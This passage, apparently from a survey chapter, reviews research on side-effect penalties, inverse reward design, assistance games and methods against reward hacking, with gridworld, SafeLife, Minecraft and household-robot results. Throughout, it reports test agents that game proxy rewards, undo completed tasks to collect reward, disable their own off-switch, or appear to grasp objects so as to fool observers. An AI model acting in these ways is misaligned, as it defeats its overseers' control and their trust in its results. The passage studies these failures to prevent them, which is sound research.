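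Relative reachability was tested in a small gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either push makes the starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. When the penalty depended only on whether the starting state could still be reached, the agent therefore took the short route. Relative reachability penalises pushing the box into the corner more, because that rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, and with this penalty the agent learned the longer route.

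The agent could do this only with a suitable $\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance. Someone setting up a robot in a real kitchen would not have such a measure.

### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, but it gives the robot a reason to prevent changes that would happen without the robot. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot is rewarded for reaching a goal square and doesn't need to touch the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so with relative reachability and a starting-state baseline, the robot took the sushi off the belt.

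An inaction baseline solves this by comparing the world with what it would have been if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for it. But this baseline can also give the robot a reason to undo its task. In a third gridworld, the robot gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With discounted relative reachability, the robot rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. A kitchen robot with the same penalty could collect its reward for tidying the table and then make it untidy again.

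The stepwise inaction baseline instead compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had skipped only its latest action. This penalises each change once, when the robot makes it, so undoing the change brings no benefit. Some harm takes time to appear, as when a robot puts a vase on the belt, so the method simulates doing nothing from both states and compares what follows. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three gridworlds.

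One way to penalize side effects is to compare the result of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This requires a way to predict the future, and doing nothing must be harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing soon leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so it isn't penalized.

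### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the best return it could get on that reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then trains on

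$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The idea is that breaking a machine interferes with many possible aims, probably including whatever the designer really wanted.

Suppose the agent has three auxiliary rewards, and after waiting for a step it could earn 8, 5 and 7 on them. If it pushes a crate into a corner instead, these become 3, 5 and 6. The changes add up to 6 and the original values to 20, so with $\lambda = 0.67$, as in the original experiments, the penalty is $0.67 \times 6/20 \approx 0.20$. If it pushes the crate to the right, the values become 7.9, 5 and 6.9, and the penalty is under 0.01. The task reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.996, so a two-step detour reduces the discounted reward by about 0.008, and the agent does better to take it.

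Turner and colleagues compared versions of this penalty in five gridworlds. In the first two, the robot could trap a crate in a corner or bump into a person pacing back and forth. In the third, the robot would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled its off-switch, and the right behaviour was to leave the switch alone. The last two tested whether the robot put a rescued vase back on a belt and whether it stopped a pallet on its way to a person.

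| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
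| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The formula penalises gains as well as losses to deter the robot from disabling its off-switch. A robot that is switched off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases what it can attain, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

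The table mostly shows that it matters which baseline is used and whether gains are counted. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same two choices. Their method has the practical advantage of not needing to compare every pair of states. In the crate world, about five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

The size of the penalty must still be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ends the rollout, after which the agent can attain nothing, so the penalty for finishing is $\lambda$. The net reward for finishing is therefore $1 - \lambda$, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal.

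### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a much larger test, built on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating patterns in marked cells or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns, which the reward ignores. Disturbing one can set off changes that spread far beyond the agent.

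The side-effect score compares the final positions of green cells with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Scores in the table below are fractions of the maximum possible damage, so 0 is perfect. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, then tested them on 100 levels for each task.

| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task performance (maximum 1) | Damage to green patterns |
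|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Create patterns | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Create patterns | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Remove patterns | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Remove patterns | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Remove patterns, with random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Remove patterns, with random growth | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Remove patterns, with random growth | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

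On the static levels, the penalty reduced damage by about a third while lowering performance modestly, and larger reductions in damage lowered performance much more. The levels with random growth contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells. On these levels the sushi problem recurred, with the agent destroying new growth to keep the board as it had been at the start. Damage to the yellow patterns rose from 0.09, about what random variation alone produces, to 0.91 with a penalty of 0.5.

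A penalty can make an agent much less useful without making it any safer. In a navigation task, even a small penalty of 0.1 reduced the share of levels the agent completed from 64% to 6.7%, while damage to green patterns stayed about the same (0.62 before and 0.65 after).

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. Random rewards over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward. They trained a neural network on 100,000 steps of random play to compress each screen into one number, and used that number as the reward. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

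| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create patterns, with random growth | 111% as much | 39% as many |

The result with random growth is the most impressive, because an agent penalized for changing the starting state usually earned no reward there. On the static tasks, that simpler penalty prevented side effects at least about as well, and much better when the agent had to remove patterns, but the agent earned less reward.

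These agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the penalty reduced side effects less, to just over half those of an agent without it. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but stayed below those of the unpenalised agent. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, the opposite of what happened in the small gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues had no explanation for this. A large enough $\lambda$ made the agent stop moving.

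### What an intact vase reveals

None of these penalties distinguishes damage from changes that people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the state of the room as evidence of what people want. People have usually been living in a room before a robot arrives, so if a fragile vase is still intact where they walk, they have probably been avoiding it.

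Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 30% chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, and someone who does care has a 1% chance. The vase survives ten crossings with probability $0.7^{10} \approx 3\%$ if the person doesn't care and $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ if they do. A robot that initially considers both equally likely and finds the vase intact after ten crossings should be about 97% confident that the person cares. If it finds the vase intact after only one crossing, it should be about 59% confident.

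Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning to complete rewards. Let $\theta$ be the weights a person, Alice, gives to features such as the number of broken vases. For any $\theta$, the probability that she would leave the room in its present state $s_0$ is

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

where each $\tau$ is a possible history of what she did. The algorithm assumes that she usually, but not always, picks good actions. It looks for the weights that make the present state most likely, with an adjustment for how plausible the weights were beforehand, and adds this inferred reward to the stated one.

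They compared this method with two penalties in gridworlds where the stated reward left something out.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Collecting apples | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Battery for the train | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
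| Vase far from Alice's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the toy-train test, the robot penalised for any change immediately broke the train to keep its position the same. The battery test shows the problem with penalising necessary effects. The train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery, but the stated reward is only for reaching a door. Both penalties counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train run out of power. With the inference method, the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was already gone and the train was still running, so it delivered the second battery.

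The method failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot couldn't infer her preference from its condition, and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and so it avoided breaking it. The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes she has been active. If it assumes only one or two actions, an intact vase is weak evidence. If it assumes too many, it still learns what to avoid but can misjudge what she wants done, because two apples in a basket suggest little effort over a hundred steps.

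Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere with natural changes because it relies on the starting state. It didn't interfere with the train, because a preference for one train position didn't help explain the state of the room. A conflict with the stated goal is harder to avoid. The five objects on the kitchen table are also part of the state that people left behind, so a robot might infer that they belong there. Shah and colleagues handled this by adjusting the relative weight of the stated and inferred rewards, and left finding a better way to combine the two to future work.

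Their version also requires exact knowledge of how the world works, features chosen by hand, and a world small enough to list every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill from a single state of an agent performing it. This shows that the inference can work beyond gridworlds, but recovering a skill is a different task from learning what to leave alone.

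### Side effects in household robots

Recent tests look for side effects in robots that run vision-language-action models. *RedVLA* (2026) documents several accidents during simple pick-and-place tasks. One robot, reaching for a tomato sauce that it had to put in a basket, knocked a wine bottle off balance with its arm. Another, which had to put a bowl on the stove, grabbed a knife lying on the bowl's rim and carried it for the rest of the task.

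*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests a wider range of hazards, using 91 dangerous household scenes with people, animals and objects at risk. The scenes are based on housing and product safety standards and surveys of home insurance. The paper argues that safety tests should account for how well a model can do its tasks. Otherwise a robot that can't lift a pan would look safe because it never spills one, just as a SafeLife agent that stands still leaves the green patterns alone.

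To penalise a physical robot for damage, engineers would first need a way to detect the damage. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can detect unsafe actions in household scenes. If engineers computed the penalty with such a model, training would favour any damage the model missed, just as it favours failures that a success detector mistakes for successes.

Another approach is constrained learning, which maximises the reward while keeping specified quantities under a limit, like the cap on hidden dirt in Osei's cleaning gridworld. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) cites SafeVLA, which applies constrained learning to vision-language-action models. It also cites a 2026 benchmark of the "success-safety gap" in such models, so they can apparently still complete tasks unsafely. Constraints can work well for hazards the designer has thought of, but somebody has to list them. Relative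 reachability and attainable utility preservation were designed to avoid the need for such a list.

There is no good evidence yet that either of those general penalties works on a household robot. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a room with 20 objects that can each be in ten places has $10^{20}$ states, or $10^{40}$ pairs. Attainable utility preservation scales better, but its SafeLife agents saw a wide area of the grid around them, and Turner and colleagues had not tested it where important parts of the scene are hidden. A kitchen robot has to use its camera images to estimate what it could still achieve. If the cereal box hides the vase, the estimate may be the same whether the vase is intact or broken.

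## Can an agent allow for the goal being misstated?

A designer who uses side-effect penalties treats the stated goal as correct and penalises the agent for disturbing anything else. A designer can also allow for the goal itself being misstated. Some methods treat the stated goal as evidence about what the designer wants and leave the agent uncertain about the rest. Others train the agent on the stated goal but limit how hard it can optimise for it.

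### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for those. The robot later comes across lava, which its terrain detectors have never encountered, and they produce a meaningless output. The reward for crossing the lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that maximises this reward may drive straight in.

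Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the world she had in mind. Let $\phi$ count the features of a route, such as the number of steps on grass, so that a route's reward is $w^\top\phi$ for some weights $w$. Alice writes the proxy weights $\tilde w$, and her true weights are $w^*$. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count when the robot maximises $\tilde w$ in the training world, the probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is

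$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

Here $P(w^*)$ is the prior, and $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written.

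Suppose half of those proxies send the robot around the lawn and half send it across, and Alice's proxy sends it around. If she wants to protect the grass, going around is worth 1 to her and going across is worth 0. If she only wants speed, going around is worth 0.5 and going across is worth 1. With $\beta = 5$, she would write a proxy that sends the robot around 99% of the time if she cares about the grass, and 8% of the time if she only wants speed. A robot that initially considers both equally likely should become about 93% confident that she cares about the grass.

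Her proxy provides no such evidence about lava because the training world contains no lava. True weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava all predict her choice equally well, so their probabilities don't change from the prior. The robot remains uncertain about lava even though the proxy gives lava a definite value.

The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. If −10 and +10 are equally likely, the average weight is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will cross the lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_i$ from the distribution and choose the route with the best worst case:

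$$\max_{\text{route}} \sum_t \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

If each step costs 0.1, a ten-step detour costs 1, much less than the possible 10 for touching lava, so the robot goes around.

Worst-case planning depends on which outcome is assigned a value of zero. If standing still has a value of zero under every sampled reward, the robot moves only when moving has a positive value under all of them. Of the reference points the researchers tried, the average features of the training world worked best. Using this average as the zero point makes the robot prefer conditions like those Alice had considered.

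### Lava without a lava detector

The tests used small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers per square and had no built-in lava detector, but it still avoided lava more often than a robot that took the proxy reward literally. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could label a lava square as a target.

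Another test involved a measurement error. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test world one sensor classified some squares as grass while the other classified them as the target. Alice's proxy used one sensor, though a proxy using the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot therefore went to a square that both sensors classified as a target.

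The assumption about training also limits the method. If the robot broke a vase in its way in Alice's test kitchen and she didn't notice, it would take this as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases. Inverse reward design can protect against things that were missing from the training world, but it treats overlooked damage there as approved. It would therefore do little to prevent an exploit the designer missed in training, such as a flipped brick that counts as lifted.

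Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The prior must include something close to the true reward. If the robot's features are the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them expresses "avoid lava". The experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

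Later work relaxed some of these requirements. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training world, rather than one reward that works in all of them, and combines the proxies as independent evidence about the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards may differ from the set of possible proxies, so a designer who can write only simple rewards may still want something more complicated. Inferring a preference from an intact vase uses similar reasoning, with the state of the room as the evidence.

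### Assistance games

A written reward is a single piece of evidence, but a person who is present keeps providing more. An assistance game is a game for two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal $\theta$ that only the person knows at the start. The person chooses actions using the current state and $\theta$, while the assistant has to use the history of what both have done. Both try to maximise

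$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{R};\, \theta)\right]$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the assistant's.

Sharing a person's reward gives an assistant a reason to wait and watch when it is unsure what the person wants. Suppose a robot assistant doesn't know whether its owner wants mugs in the rack or on the shelf, and each mug earns 1 in the right place and −1 in the wrong one. If both places are equally likely, putting a mug away now has an expected reward of 0. If the robot first watches the owner put away one mug and becomes 90% sure of the right place, the expected reward for putting away the next mug rises to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

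An assistance game also removes one reason for the agent to deceive. The robot hand in front of the camera earned reward because people thought it was grasping the object. Misleading the person in an assistance game earns no reward in itself, because the reward depends on $\theta$ and not on the person's opinion of the result.

Researchers had mostly studied these games in small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

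### Helping to build an unknown house

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or contains one of nine types of block. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. The goal is a complete house from a collection that people had built in Minecraft. The person sees the plan but the assistant doesn't. If $d(s,\theta)$ is the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to turn the current state $s$ into the goal, the shared reward for moving to state $s'$ is

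$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. As with potential-based shaping, the players can't gain reward by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily learned to build a house when given the plan, but learned to build almost nothing without it. The shared reward is noisy because it includes the results of the person's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points.

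Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but it meant the game was no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn reward by stopping the person from doing something and then doing it itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network has four outputs:

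- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- the person's likely next action
- the expected future reward
- promising actions for the assistant

A search procedure then simulates sequences of both players' actions, using these predictions in place of the unknown goal and human choices. If the network predicts an 80% chance that a cell should be wood, placing wood there has an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The network learns to predict the house directly from the plans used in training, so it doesn't have to work out the connection from a noisy total reward.

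They tested each assistant in 1,000 games on new houses, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person completed more of the house with 21% fewer actions. Removing the search after training made no difference, so the search helped mainly by training the network to choose better actions.

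### Does the assistant understand real people?

The main objection to assistance games is that the assistant learns to interpret a model of a person, so it may misread real people if the model is wrong. For example, an assistant trained with a model of a perfectly efficient person might treat every block a real person misplaces as part of the plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Two used reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible. They predicted human actions poorly and built too fast, completing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. Models that imitated 18 recordings of five people predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The best combination used imitation to suggest actions and search to choose among them. It completed 75% of the house in ten minutes, compared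 with 80% for real people.

They trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the efficient builders generally did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best. The researchers then tested an assistant trained with a combined model on 16 people. Each person built one house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, the person worked alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper.

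People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, then removed the extra blocks after the person broke one of them.

This answers the objection well for one kind of task. The study had only sixteen participants, and it made the assistant's job easier by showing them an exact plan, while someone tidying a kitchen may not know where everything should go until they see it there. The model of the person also came from people playing the same game, so it may not work for people using a household robot.

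The assistant is also uncertain only about which house the person wants. The reward still gives every block equal weight and gives no weight to anything outside the plan. If the person cared more about the front door than the back wall, the assistant could not represent that preference, however long it watched. Like inverse reward design, the method can correct only mistakes that its set of possible goals allows for.

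### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't list the possible goals can instead limit how far training moves the agent from behaviour that is already acceptable. This approach requires a base policy, such as one trained on human demonstrations. *Correlated Proxies* calls a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy may be completely wrong elsewhere. In the motorway-merging task, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times under normal driving, but not once a car stops on the slip road.

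Let $r$ be the correlation. Measure each policy's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy, and call it $G_{\text{true}}$ for the true reward and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ for the proxy. The paper proves that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Chi-squared ($\chi^2$) measures how much the two policies differ in the states and actions they visit. A value of 2 means the states and actions the new policy visits are, on average, three times as common under it as under the base policy.

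The bound follows from writing the rescaled proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error uncorrelated with that reward. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any increase in the proxy beyond $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ must come from the true reward. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2 = 2$, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

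The paper therefore trains on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This penalty compares how often situations occur, while the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Small changes in action can add up to a large change in state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range, though its individual actions looked normal. The $\chi^2$ penalty is also much harsher on rare behaviour. If a situation becomes 100 times as common, its contribution to $\chi^2$ grows with that ratio, while its contribution to KL grows with the ratio's logarithm, about 4.6.

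The table gives the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. The last column is for an agent trained on the true reward itself.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
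| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the one it was meant to improve on. The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented this in all five tests. It achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in pandemic policy.

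These results are a best case, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. The test closest to a household robot is the tomato task, where a robot waters plants on a small grid. The proxy rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants look watered. None of the tests involved a robot handling objects.

The theorem also doesn't cover policies that visit anything the base policy never visits, because $\chi^2$ is then infinite. If the base policy never puts away all five objects, the theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a policy that does. If the base policy already opens the wrong drawer fairly often, staying close to it does little to discourage that. In the drawer experiment, gentler optimisation only slowed the increase in wrong-object failures.

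### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

The $\chi^2$ penalty still trains on a single proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train for the worst of them. They show that this worst case has a simple formula. With the same units as before, it is

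$$r\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

In the example with $r = 0.8$, $G_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, this gives 0.20, compared with 0.19 from the earlier bound. The new formula never gives a lower value than the earlier bound, but both are positive only when $G_{\text{proxy}}$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. So the robust method describes the worst case more accurately but does not guarantee improvement for any more policies.

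Liu and colleagues reran the same five tests. The base policy scores 0 in every column of the table. The worst case leaves out situations the base policy never encountered.

| Environment | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, robust | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
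| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The robust method improved the worst case in all five tests, but it earned less true reward in three of them. In pandemic policy, the $\chi^2$ penalty did worse than the base policy this time, while the robust method did better.

Every worst-case score in the table is negative. An agent that kept the base policy would score 0, so the robust training was far from maximizing the worst-case score in traffic or pandemic policy. The trained policies did beat the base policy in both tests when scores were averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen rewards that fit the correlation.

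Part of the difficulty is measuring $\chi^2$. Both methods train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate how unusual each situation is. Liu and colleagues found that the original training of this network stopped too early, so the agent could visit situations the base policy never visited without receiving the full penalty. Training the network for longer roughly halved the time the traffic agent spent in such situations, and the robust method reduced it to zero.

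The designer must also choose $r$, which can't be measured without the true reward. In traffic, a robust policy trained with $r = 0.3$ had a worst case of −268, as shown in the table. A policy trained with $r = 0.9$, which puts much more trust in the proxy, scored −95,100 in the same evaluation. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the value of individual actions when the estimates behind them disagree. Five networks estimate the value of each action, and three annotators score its reward. If $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ the spread among the networks and $\sigma_h$ the spread among the annotators, the agent prefers the action with the highest

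$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

The experiments used $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. An action worth 4 with a spread of 1 from each source therefore scores $4/3 \approx 1.3$, and loses to an action worth 2 with no spread. When an action's value is negative, spread raises its score instead, so an action worth −4 with the same spread scores about −1.3.

In the main test, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal worth 10, and three trap squares give a misleading reward of 4. Over the last 100 rollouts, a standard algorithm visited the traps about 4,290 times, while Singha's agent visited them 274 times, a 93.6% reduction.

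It is less clear that the agent learned to do the task. On a smaller grid, where each step subtracts 0.1 from the return and a rollout lasts at most 40 steps, its true return was −4.0, the return for never reaching the goal. But the paper also reports an observed return of 9.1 for the same agent, which would fit reaching the goal in about ten steps.

Disagreement between annotators also revealed the traps in this test, because Singha simulated them and made one much noisier on trap squares than elsewhere. Real reward errors needn't cause any disagreement. When the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, several people watching from the same camera would probably all have been fooled.

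Singha also trained one-legged and two-legged simulated walkers. On the two-legged body, standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, while Singha's agent stayed near 110. The paper takes a return of 110 as a sign of stable walking because a separate policy with a penalty for jerky joint movements averaged 108. But two policies can have the same return and walk very differently, so the match is weak evidence that the agent walked well.

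### What each method needs in advance

These methods all replace part of a perfect goal specification with something else that the designer has to provide.

| Method | What the designer must already have | Most relevant embodied test |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A training world where the proxy works, and a prior that includes the true reward | Navigation on a small grid |
| Assistance game | A person who knows the goal and acts on it, a model of that person, and many example goals | Building houses in Minecraft with real people |
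| χ² penalty or robust optimisation | An acceptable base policy and an estimate of $r$ | Simulated traffic and a tomato-watering grid |
| Uncertainty discounting | Estimates that disagree where the reward is wrong | Simulated walking bodies |

For the kitchen table, the choice depends largely on whether the owner is at home. An assistance game suits an owner who has started tidying, since each object they put away is evidence about what they want done with the rest. If the owner is at work, the robot has nobody to watch, but a policy trained on demonstrations could serve as the base policy for a $\chi^2$ penalty, provided it sometimes finishes the job without breaking anything. Inverse reward design fits better if the robot already works well in one kitchen and has to move to another with unfamiliar objects.

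The methods could also be combined. Liu and colleagues tested a version of robust optimisation in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the worst-case weights show which features the policy handles badly. For the robust traffic policy, nearly all the weight fell on the distance between cars. The designer could then state more carefully how much distance matters, or the system could ask about it, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed asking follow-up questions about lava. Liu and colleagues leave this to future work.
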